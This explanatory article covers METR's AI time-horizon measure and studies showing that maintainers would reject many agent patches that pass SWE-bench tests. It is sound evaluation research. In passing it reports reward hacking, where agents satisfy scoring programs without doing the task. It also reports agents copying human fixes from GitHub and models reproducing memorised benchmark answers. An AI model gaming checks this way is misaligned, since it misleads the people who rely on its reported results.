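# Test-only scoring and its effect on AI time horizons and software automation forecasts

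## What is a time horizon, and how is it measured?

An AI system's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can complete by how long they take a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours on software work should succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a human expert two hours. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. Its chart of time horizons against model release dates has since spread widely, and forecasters use it to estimate when AI could take over software engineering and, after that, AI research.

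Almost all the data behind the chart come from test-only scoring, in which a task counts as done if the result passes an automated check. Software teams normally also require a maintainer to read the change and agree to keep it, and maintainers reject a good deal of code that passes its tests. Time horizons based on tests may therefore be too long, or may grow at a different pace from horizons based on maintainers' decisions.

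### How software teams and benchmarks check code

Programmers keep a project's code in a repository, which stores the files and the history of every change to them. Someone who wants to fix a bug or add a feature opens a pull request, a proposed change that others can read and comment on. A maintainer reviews it, may ask for revisions, and merges it into the main code or rejects it.

Most repositories also contain automated tests, which are short programs that run a piece of the code and compare the result with the right answer. A test for a sorting function might run it on the list 3, 1, 2 and check that it returns 1, 2, 3. Tests are attractive for benchmarks because they run quickly, cost little and usually give the same result when repeated, but they check only the behaviour that somebody thought to specify.

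SWE-bench Verified, the best-known benchmark of this kind, consists of 500 tasks that OpenAI released in 2024 after people screened a larger academic set. The tasks come from large open-source projects such as Django and matplotlib. Each one starts from a real issue (a written report of a fault or a missing feature) that a human developer resolved with a pull request. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it was just before that fix, but not the tests that will decide its score. It then produces a patch, which is a set of edits to the files.

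To score the patch, a program applies it to the old code, adds the tests from the human pull request and runs two groups of them. The first group failed before the human fix and passed after it, so these tests show whether the fault is gone. The second group passed both before and after, so these show whether the patch broke something that used to work. The task counts as solved if every test in both groups passes. Nobody reads the patch, so duplicating a function that exists elsewhere in the project, ignoring the project's style or leaving the documentation out of date would not change the score.

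### From human timings to a horizon

METR's own suite mostly consists of other tasks, but a program scores those too. METR added a measure of how long the tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, used 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software problems that take people between one minute and 30 hours. Seven were eight-hour machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench. The other 66 were single steps of one to 30 seconds, which the researchers wrote so that the scale could also measure the much weaker models from before 2023. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. An eight-hour task is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies on past data 30-fold.

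The researchers then hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and timed them. They used timings from more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. Only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks, from HCAST and RE-Bench, succeeded. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If one expert takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long, whereas an ordinary average would be two and a half. The researchers had no human timings for 21 of the HCAST tasks, so they estimated the lengths themselves.

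After people have attempted the tasks, an agent does. An agent is a model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and passes the results back to it. In the 2025 paper, each agent attempted each task about eight times. METR now uses six runs per task, or roughly 1,000 per model, according to its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Every run has a limit on time and on the amount of text the model may process.

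A program scores each run, and METR converts the score to success or failure. Many tasks are already pass/fail. For tasks where the program returns a number, such as how much faster the code became, METR sets a threshold at human level. On HCAST tasks, the threshold is the target the human experts were trying to reach. On RE-Bench, it is the average score people achieved in seven to nine hours.

Language models and keyword searches flag runs that may involve reward hacking, where an agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. METR then has several people check the flagged runs and correct the scores if necessary. This removes cheating but doesn't establish whether a maintainer would accept the work that agents did honestly.

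The last step is a curve. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and METR describes the fall for each agent with a logistic function of the logarithm of human time:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a human expert and p(t) is the predicted chance that the agent succeeds. The fitting procedure chooses h and b for each agent. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half whatever the value of b, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, b, sets how steeply success falls off. The odds of success are (h/t)^b, so doubling the length of a task divides the odds by 2^b. An agent with a large b does nearly everything below its horizon and almost nothing above it, while a small b gives a long, gentle slope. (Kwa and colleagues write the same curve as a logistic function of β(log h − log t), and with natural logarithms b is their β.)

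Using the logarithm of task length assumes that, for an AI, the step from 3 to 30 minutes is as big as the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both multiply the length by ten. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this by fitting a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that difficulty for AI barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but that the assumption holds fairly well elsewhere. So a model that moved from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon made a much smaller advance than one that moved from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

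### A worked example

METR published two points on the curve for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. The 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, and the 80% horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts four successes in five, was 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). These two points are enough to determine b and therefore the whole curve. With h = 137 minutes, t = 25 minutes and p = 0.8, the formula gives (25/137)^b = 0.25, so b ≈ 0.815.

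| Human time for the task | Predicted success for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

A model's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. GPT-5 had some chance of completing a task that takes a person a full day, but it also failed one time in ten on ten-minute tasks. This is why the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon for the models in the 2025 paper. Extrapolating the same formula gives GPT-5 a 99% horizon of about half a minute, but that estimate is not very reliable. METR does not publish 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks, and a handful of broken tasks could swing the result.

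### What the figure does not mean

The hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long a task takes a human expert, not how long an agent can run. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write in one go what a person would build up in stages.

A 50% time horizon of two hours does not mean that a model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. METR found that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A collection of short tasks also does not count as one long task. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR's long tasks are more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a fault that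 only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

METR times human experts who are seeing a task for the first time, with the same instructions as the agent, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. On a small set of pull requests from METR's own repositories, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. Agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. On those tasks, two hours of contractor time corresponds to between 7 and 24 minutes for a maintainer.

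A time horizon does not measure the share of jobs that AI can automate, and an eight-hour horizon does not mean that an AI can do an employee's full day of work. METR's task suite covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Even within software, most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score.

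### How fast horizons have grown

The leading models' horizons fall close to a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale against release date, which means they have grown exponentially. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, while OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues fitted a line to the logarithms of the horizons and found a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The doubling time for 80% horizons was 204 days, so requiring higher reliability shortened the horizons but barely changed their growth rate.

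The same paper showed a hint of acceleration, since o3 was above the long-run trend line. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. METR released a revised suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. It used the same method but added longer tasks, which were needed because most of the original tasks had taken contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). On the new suite, the doubling time for models released since 2023 was about 131 days.

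Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next revision in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the revision adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original suite. The doubling time is now about 3.6 months. A seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by a little over 3 each year, a 131-day doubling time by about 7, and a 3.6-month doubling time by about 10.

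Time horizons have become harder to measure precisely as they have grown. METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the method's developers. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had an estimated horizon of around 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally. The test suite has few very long tasks, and more of those have guessed rather than measured human completion times. The model also passed nearly every task, and with so few failures, passing a few more or fewer tasks can greatly change the estimate of the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%.

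In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the 1.1 suite. The November suite can measure longer time horizons. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. This figure is second-hand, so it is best treated as a rough estimate.

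### Level, slope and the choice of scorer

The trend line's level is how long the horizon is at a given date, and its slope is how fast the horizon doubles. Some errors affect only the level. If METR's experts had all taken twice as long as they should have, every horizon would be twice its correct length, but the doubling time would still be right. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope than in any single model's horizon for a similar reason. A suite that happens to contain easy tasks lengthens every model's measured horizon.

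METR treats the human time for each task as known exactly. In an independent re-analysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) instead carried the uncertainty in those times through the calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons themselves were much less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

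Errors that vary with task length can distort the trend in time horizons, because newer models do longer tasks. METR encountered such an error when it applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, which uses annotators' estimates of task length instead of measured times. The doubling time was around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own suite. The annotators probably underestimated the length of the easiest tasks more than that of the hard ones, which made the weaker models' horizons too short and growth look too fast.

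A change of scorer could have either effect. Suppose reviewers would merge a share q of the runs that pass the tests, and q is 0.8 at every task length. The chance of a mergeable result is then q × p(t). On GPT-5's curve, this chance is one half where p(t) is 0.625, so the horizon is 73 minutes instead of 137. If other models have the same q and b, their horizons are also multiplied by 0.53. The trend line drops but keeps its slope, and models reach any given horizon a little under one doubling time later, or about four months at the 131-day pace. The drop grows quickly as q falls. If q is 0.5 or below, the chance of a mergeable result never reaches one half, so there is no 50% merge horizon.

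If q falls as tasks get longer, because a bigger change gives a reviewer more to object to, the merge horizon falls further below the test horizon for newer models than for older ones. For example, if the test horizon doubles four times while the merge horizon drops from a half of it to an eighth, the merge horizon doubles only twice. A test horizon that doubles every four months then corresponds to a merge horizon that doubles every eight. But q could also rise, if newer models write code that reviewers like better, and the gap would then narrow. In a forecast that extends the line for several years, a wrong slope causes much more error than a starting point that is too high.

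## How much agent code that passes tests would maintainers merge?

The effect of a stricter scorer depends on the conditional merge rate, the share of test-passing changes that reviewers would merge (q in the last example). METR has measured this rate twice. In August 2025, METR researchers reviewed 15 pull requests by one model and found that none could be merged without changes. In March 2026, maintainers of three well-known Python projects reviewed patches by five models and accepted about 40% of those that had passed the tests. The same maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes that their projects had merged. Adjusting for the reviewers' strictness raises the agents' rate to about 58%.

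### Eighteen issues from two projects

METR's *Research Update*, published in August 2025, used 18 issues from two large open-source projects. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a library of general-purpose JavaScript functions, and three from hypothesis, a testing tool for Python. Developers who knew the projects well had already resolved these issues during an earlier METR experiment, taking 20 minutes to four hours on each, and 1.3 hours on average. METR's researchers chose issues whose human fix came with unit tests, starting with the shortest.

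METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a copy of each project with the necessary software already installed. The agent could not see the tests from the human pull request. METR told it to test its own solution, run any linting steps (automatic checks for style and common mistakes) and open a pull request with evidence that the change worked. METR dropped several runs in which the agent found the human solution on GitHub.

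The agent passed the hidden tests in 38% of runs (95% interval ±19 points). METR then picked one run at random for each of the 18 issues and had time to give 15 of them a holistic review, which asks whether a project could merge the change without substantial extra work. None of the 15 met that standard, including the four that had passed every test. The reviewers sorted the problems into five types, and one pull request could have several.

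| Problem | Runs that failed the tests (11) | Runs that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Linting, formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

Apart from the first row, the two columns look similar. Agents that got the functionality right neglected the documentation about as often as agents that got it wrong. But the right-hand column is based on four runs, so a single run changes any figure in it by 25 percentage points.

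METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make one of these pull requests mergeable. Those that passed the tests needed 26 minutes on average, and none needed less than 15. The 26-minute average is about a third of the time the original developers took for the whole job, so the agent had done a good part of the work. The estimates are rough because METR's researchers compared the agent's code with the human version without asking the projects' maintainers.

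The finding that none of the 15 changes was mergeable is less decisive than it sounds, because only the four that passed the tests help estimate how often maintainers would merge code that passes. If maintainers would merge half of all test-passing changes, a sample of four would still contain no mergeable ones about one time in 16.

The two projects also have hundreds of contributors and require thorough tests and documentation. METR notes that many software teams ask for less. Maintainers of a less strict project would have accepted some of these faults, but probably not all. Each of the 15 pull requests had at least three of the five problems, so maintainers who didn't care about tests would still have found at least two in each.

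### A function that works but needs repair

One of the stdlib-js issues asked for a function called slice-grapheme-clusters. A grapheme cluster is what a reader sees as a single character. The emoji for a family of four is one grapheme cluster, but computers store it as several joined symbols, and JavaScript's built-in slicing can cut it in the middle. The new function had to take a text, a start position and an end position, and return the whole clusters in between. Positions count from zero, so given the emoji for a tulip, a slice of pizza and a pointing hand, with start 1 and end 2, it should return the pizza.

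The human developer's version counts the clusters with an existing library function. It then goes through the text, copies the clusters in the range, and stops at the end position. The agent's version adds a helper function that lists every break between clusters, then uses that list to count the clusters and cut the text at the right breaks. It also checks the type of each input, which METR considered redundant.

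The agent's version passed all 26 tests, which cover ten kinds of input, including skin-tone emoji, Hindi text and negative positions. METR judged the two versions functionally identical but still found four of the five problems in the agent's pull request: too few tests, inadequate documentation, formatting errors, and code that was longer than necessary because it didn't use the existing function. Merging it would have given the maintainers a second piece of counting code to maintain. METR estimated that the repair would take 15 minutes.

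Tests can also miss real differences in behaviour. Another issue was a request for a function that applies an operation to each element of an array. The agent's version returned the array afterwards and skipped empty slots, while the human version did neither. None of the six tests covered these differences, and METR's reviewer couldn't tell from the issue which behaviour was right, so a maintainer would have had to decide.

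### Four maintainers and 296 patches

In March 2026, METR published *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, by Whitfill, Wu, Becker and Rush. This time the reviewers were maintainers, who decide whether to merge such changes in practice. Two maintain scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one maintains Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one maintains pytest (a testing tool). The three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and agents pass the tests on these 95 about as often as on the full set.

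The researchers took patches from existing agent runs by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The maintainers reviewed 296 of these patches, most of which had passed the tests. The tasks were small. The original human fixes changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the August study.

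Each maintainer saw the patches as pull requests on GitHub, in a private copy of the project as it stood before the fix. The maintainers knew that some patches came from people, but not which ones. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how far the patch had progressed towards being mergeable. A maintainer could review several patches for the same issue, each from a different model. METR checked whether this made later reviews harsher or more lenient and found no sign of either.

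A maintainer may reject a patch because they are being stricter than usual that day, or because they disagree with whoever merged the original. To measure how often this happens, METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them, a rate METR calls the golden baseline. Most of the rejected human patches were probably near misses, since the maintainers rated about 85% of all the human patches as at least 80% of the way to mergeable.

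METR then divides every merge rate by 0.68, so that an agent as acceptable as the human developers would score 100%. Test scores stay the same because all the human patches pass the tests. Across the five models, an average of 57.6% of patches passed the tests and maintainers would have merged 22.7%, a gap of 34.9 percentage points. (These two averages are calculated from the gaps that METR reports.) Dividing 22.7 by 0.68 raises the merge rate to 33.4% and narrows the gap to 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7.

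The same averages imply that maintainers accepted 39% of test-passing patches (22.7 of every 57.6), and the adjustment raises this to 58%. METR says maintainers would reject roughly half of these patches, which is between the raw and adjusted figures.

METR's error bars leave out the uncertainty in the baseline. The 68% acceptance rate for human patches comes from only 47 patches, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. The adjusted gap would be about 16 points at 55% and about 30 at 81%. The maintainers may also have recognized some changes that their projects had merged years before and judged them more leniently, in which case 68% is too high and the adjusted gap too wide. These problems make the 24-point estimate less precise than it looks, though they don't remove the gap.

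Lowering the bar for acceptance doesn't remove the gap between test scores and maintainers' judgments. METR repeated the analysis and counted a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to mergeable. The agents' adjusted scores were still roughly half of their test scores, so objections to minor details can't explain most of the rejections.

The gap varied a lot between projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so it's unclear whether their gaps reflect the project's standards or the reviewer's. A different set of three projects could have changed the average by several points.

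### How realistic was the review?

The maintainers worked without continuous integration, the service that automatically runs a project's tests and style checks on each new pull request, because it would not run on such old versions of the code. Reviewers rely on these checks. In the survey behind *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 66.5% of respondents said they wanted an AI-written pull request to pass continuous integration or tests before they would review it, the most common condition. METR told its maintainers that the patches had passed tests, but nothing had checked the style. In ordinary work, an agent could see a failed style check and fix the fault before anyone read the code.

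The golden baseline corrects for only some of this. The human patches went through the same review, so the baseline accounts for maintainers becoming more cautious without their usual tools. But the human authors had presumably already fixed whatever the automatic checks found at the time, and the agents had not.

Using old issues raises a similar problem, because a maintainer may judge a patch from several years ago by rules that the project adopted later. The baseline works better here because the human patches are just as old.

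METR also made two concessions to the agents. It deleted stray debugging files from their patches, and it asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any. The second concession is large, since all four test-passing pull requests in the August study had too few tests, even though the instructions mentioned testing. It is hard to say whether the concessions outweigh the missing style checks.

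### Why maintainers rejected patches

Maintainers who rejected a patch chose from three main reasons: it didn't properly resolve the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as saying that the first reason accounted for "a meaningful chunk" of rejections. In these cases the code was wrong even though it passed the tests, so looser style rules would not have made it mergeable.

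The mix of reasons for rejecting patches differed between models. METR had 30 test-passing patches to review from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 51 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The newer model produced many more mergeable patches, but also more that passed the tests without resolving the issue. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on nine more issues, but the share of its patches that maintainers would merge hardly rose. Many patches that would previously have failed the tests now passed but fell short on code quality.

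Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests only slightly more often than Opus 4 and improved mostly in code quality. GPT-5's test results were close to those of both Anthropic models, but its code quality was substantially worse. So two models with nearly the same benchmark score can differ considerably in how much of their code a maintainer would merge.

### Would better prompting or feedback close the gap?

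METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, and it does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable code. It also notes that the agents had a single attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. The human patches in the baseline were the final versions, after any such revision. Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 have since tested whether better prompting improves quality.

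*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) collected 823 rules from the contributor documentation of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified and wrote a small program to check each one. The rules are specific to each project. For example, Django requires an issue number in the message that describes a change, while Flask forbids one. Four 2026 models, mostly smaller and cheaper ones, then attempted all 500 tasks and packaged each solution as a pull request.

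At first the agents received only a link to the documentation and an instruction to read it before starting. They tried to open it in 29% of runs, retrieved any of the text in 13%, and broke 43% of the rules that applied. The researchers then put all the rules in a local file, which the agents opened in 92% of runs. Compliance rose from 57% to 66%, and the agents resolved about as many issues as before.

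The improvement depended heavily on the kind of rule. With one of the two scaffolds, compliance rose from 60% to 87% for rules on how to record changes and from 41% to 56% for rules on code quality. Compliance with documentation rules didn't improve. These figures don't translate directly into merge rates, since a maintainer may overlook a broken rule. In addition, about half of the violations were in how the agent worked, such as not running the test suite before recording a change, and wouldn't be visible in the finished patch.

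*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents comply with one extra requirement when fixing a bug. It used language models to build 303 repair tasks based on requests that reviewers had made on real pull requests, such as having an error message name the data type that caused the error. Each task had one test for the bug and another for the requirement, and the agents received written descriptions of the bug and the requirement. Of 644 repairs that fixed the bug, 221 (34%) broke the requirement.

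The researchers left out requests about formatting, naming and documentation, so these failures concern how the code behaves. The 34% shows that stating a requirement often isn't enough, but it is not an estimate for ordinary pull requests, because the researchers planted the bugs deliberately and chose requirements that are easy to violate. Together, the two benchmarks suggest that better instructions would close part of the gap METR found, and that the size of that part depends on the model. In Dang and colleagues' experiment, having the rules available improved GPT-5.6 Luna's score by up to 16 points and Kimi K2.5's by as little as one.

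Feedback would probably help more. A reviewer could have pointed out most of the faults in the August study, such as missing documentation, in a sentence each, and METR saw the agent make decent but incomplete progress on them. But neither METR study let an agent respond to a review, so the size of the effect is unknown. If a maintainer has to read each patch, explain what is wrong and read it again, the agent has not completed the task alone, and a time horizon is supposed to measure what agents can do alone.

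Feedback would take less human effort if another model could give it. Models may do better on work that a program can score because developers train them partly by rewarding them for passing automatic checks. METR suggested that this gap is less likely to last if language models can judge documentation and style well enough to reward those in training too.

### Tests that reject good code

Tests can also fail a patch that a maintainer would accept. The March study counted every patch that failed the tests as unmergeable, so such errors would make the agents' merge rate look too low. METR had maintainers review 31 failed patches, covering 27 issues, and found one issue where the tests had rejected valid work. Correcting for this rate barely changed the results.

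OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported far more faults in the benchmark's tests. At least six software engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem description didn't mention.

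Tests can fail a patch that solves the problem the agent was given. In one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the agent has to make the tool's diagrams take account of type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a value holds. The tests import a function named get_annotation, because the human developer happened to use that name, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In a task from sympy, a mathematics library, the tests cover three separate issues that the human pull request fixed, but the agent reads about only one of them.

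OpenAI's 59.4% and METR's one in 27 measure different things. OpenAI looked only at problems that a strong model kept failing, where bad tests are likely to be concentrated, and the flawed problems it found make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI also asked whether a test could reject correct code, while METR asked whether a maintainer would merge a particular patch that had failed. A patch that fails an unfair test can also be wrong for other reasons.

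However, METR's sample is small and not random. One in 27 is statistically compatible with a true acceptance rate as high as 19% for patches that failed the tests. At that rate, the adjusted gap of 24 points would shrink to about 12. Faulty tests could therefore account for a sizable part of the gap, though probably not all of it.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of certain tasks or their human fixes from memory. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter called edit_only that the description doesn't clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from Django's release notes. Memorization raises test scores without improving skill. It may also raise merge rates, since the project has already accepted the human fix, so its effect on the gap between test scores and merge rates is unclear.

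OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated review marked 27.4% of the 731 public tasks as broken, and human engineers marked 34.1%. Many of these tasks reject correct solutions, as in SWE-bench Verified. But the engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks was that the tests cover too little, so an incomplete solution can pass. Some errors in test-only scores on such benchmarks therefore raise the score and others lower it, and they don't reliably cancel out.

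### Models from 2026

The newest model in the March study came out in September 2025, and several generations have followed it. According to The Decoder, Joel Becker, who co-wrote the study, argued at the time that such gaps may not last long, because even a two- to tenfold shortfall soon disappears when capabilities double every three to six months. METR has not repeated the review with newer models, and *Notes*, its list of shorter research posts, shows no later maintainer review up to mid-November 2026.

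Repeating the study on the same benchmark would now mostly test the conditional merge rate, the share of test-passing patches that maintainers would merge. In tests by the model-testing company Vals AI, Claude Opus 5 passed 97% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that take people between 15 minutes and an hour, and 90% of those that take one to four hours. At a 97% pass rate, the gap between the pass rate and the merge rate would be about 41 points if maintainers still accepted 58% of test-passing patches after adjustment. If they now accepted 90%, the gap would be about 10 points.

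The closest substitute comes from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark that Cognition built with more than 20 open-source maintainers, who spent over 40 hours on each task. The maintainers listed the conditions a change must meet before they would merge it, and a solution that fails any of them scores zero. Other criteria, such as readability, only affect how many points a passing solution earns. Programs check most of the conditions, and a language model judges those that programs can't. The agents also receive the project's guidelines on testing and style, so they are less likely to fail because they didn't know the rules.

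One task is to write a function called LOG_WARNING that prints all of a program's warnings. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and the rest directly to the place where that function currently prints. The output is correct, but if someone later changes where LOG_WARNING prints, only the first line of each multi-line warning will move. An ordinary test would not have detected this problem, but the maintainer treated it as a reason to refuse the change.

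Opus 4.8 led the first version of the benchmark in June 2026, with 34.3% on its 100 hardest tasks. By late October, according to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% and GPT-6 Astra 53.3% on a revised version. On a new, harder set, they scored 45.5% and 42.8%. These scores aren't merge rates, because a solution that a maintainer would accept can still lose points for style, and Cognition selected difficult tasks. The standard may also be higher than the one maintainers apply, because in 80% of the new tasks the reference solution differs from the change the project merged. Cognition doesn't publish scores for the same tasks with tests alone, so the benchmark doesn't give the share of solutions passing tests that maintainers would merge.

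*ExpertCrowd-SWE* takes a similar approach, with 100 tasks from 87 projects and graders that include conditions a maintainer would insist on. Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, including partial credit (Pigott, 2026). On 80 of the 100 tasks, no model earned full marks in all five of its runs.

Only Senior SWE-Bench, from the data company Snorkel, scores 2026 models on the same tasks both with and without a quality standard. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion*, reports that Claude Opus 5 passed the behavioural tests on 62.1% of tasks. Its score fell to 34.7% when the scoring also accounted for bloated code and departures from the project's usual practices. That is 56% of the test-only score, close to METR's adjusted 58%. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also scored 34.7% with the quality standard, but their test-only scores were lower, so their scores fell less.

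The 56% and 58% figures may be close by coincidence. Senior SWE-Bench uses different tasks, has two language models judge quality in place of maintainers, and has no baseline of human-written changes to show how strict those judges are. Still, the 27-point gap for a leading model of July 2026 is evidence that the problem persists in newer models.

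## How far does a stricter standard shorten the time horizon?

METR has measured this once, in an appendix to its March 2026 review study. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes when passing the tests counted as success, and about 8 minutes when a maintainer also had to accept the patch. METR describes the test-based figure as roughly a sevenfold overstatement.

Success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer, so a moderate loss of successes shortens the horizon a lot. The horizon can therefore drop sevenfold even though maintainers accepted about two in five of the patches that passed the tests. By the same arithmetic, the true figure could easily be threefold or ninefold.

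### Test and merge horizons for five models

For each of the study's five models, METR fitted one logistic curve to the test results and another to the maintainers' decisions.

| Model | Test horizon | Merge horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes | 20 |
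| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes | 6 |

The ratios in the last column use METR's rounded minutes, which is probably why Sonnet 4.5's ratio is six rather than seven. The geometric mean of the ratios is also about six. GPT-5's ratio is much higher, which is consistent with its weaker code quality, but because of rounding alone it could be anywhere from 15 to 26.

These horizons don't apply to other sets of tasks. GPT-5's test horizon was 39 minutes here and 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's own suite, which has different tasks and human times that were mostly measured rather than estimated. The ratio between the test horizon and the stricter one is more likely to apply elsewhere, because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor doesn't change it.

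### Why the horizon falls so much

If maintainers accept the same share q of test-passing patches at every task length, as in the earlier GPT-5 example, the merge horizon is the length at which the agent's test pass rate, p(t), equals 0.5/q. With q = 0.6, that pass rate is 83%.

The agent needs much shorter tasks to raise its pass rate from 50% to 83%. Its odds of success must rise from 1:1 to 5:1, and halving a task's length multiplies the odds by only 2^b, where b is the steepness of the success curve. With b = 0.8, each halving multiplies the odds by 1.74, so a fivefold increase takes almost three halvings. The merge horizon is then about seven and a half times shorter than the test horizon.

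Putting p = 0.5/q into the equation for the success curve gives a general formula:

merge horizon = test horizon × (2q − 1)^(1/b)

The next table shows how many times shorter the merge horizon is for different values of q and b.

| Share of passing patches merged (q) | b = 1 | b = 0.8 | b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 7.5 | 15 |
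| 0.55 | 10 | 18 | 46 |
| 0.5 or less | no horizon | no horizon | no horizon |

Rejecting one passing patch in ten hardly matters, but near q = 0.5 small changes matter enormously.

Much of this reduction comes from measuring the horizon at 50% success. With q = 0.6 and b = 0.8, the 50% horizon shrinks 7.5-fold, but the 25% horizon (the length at which the agent succeeds a quarter of the time) shrinks only 2.6-fold. An 80% merge horizon would not exist. A 50% horizon that is seven times shorter therefore doesn't mean that the agent is a seventh as useful.

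### How steep are the curves?

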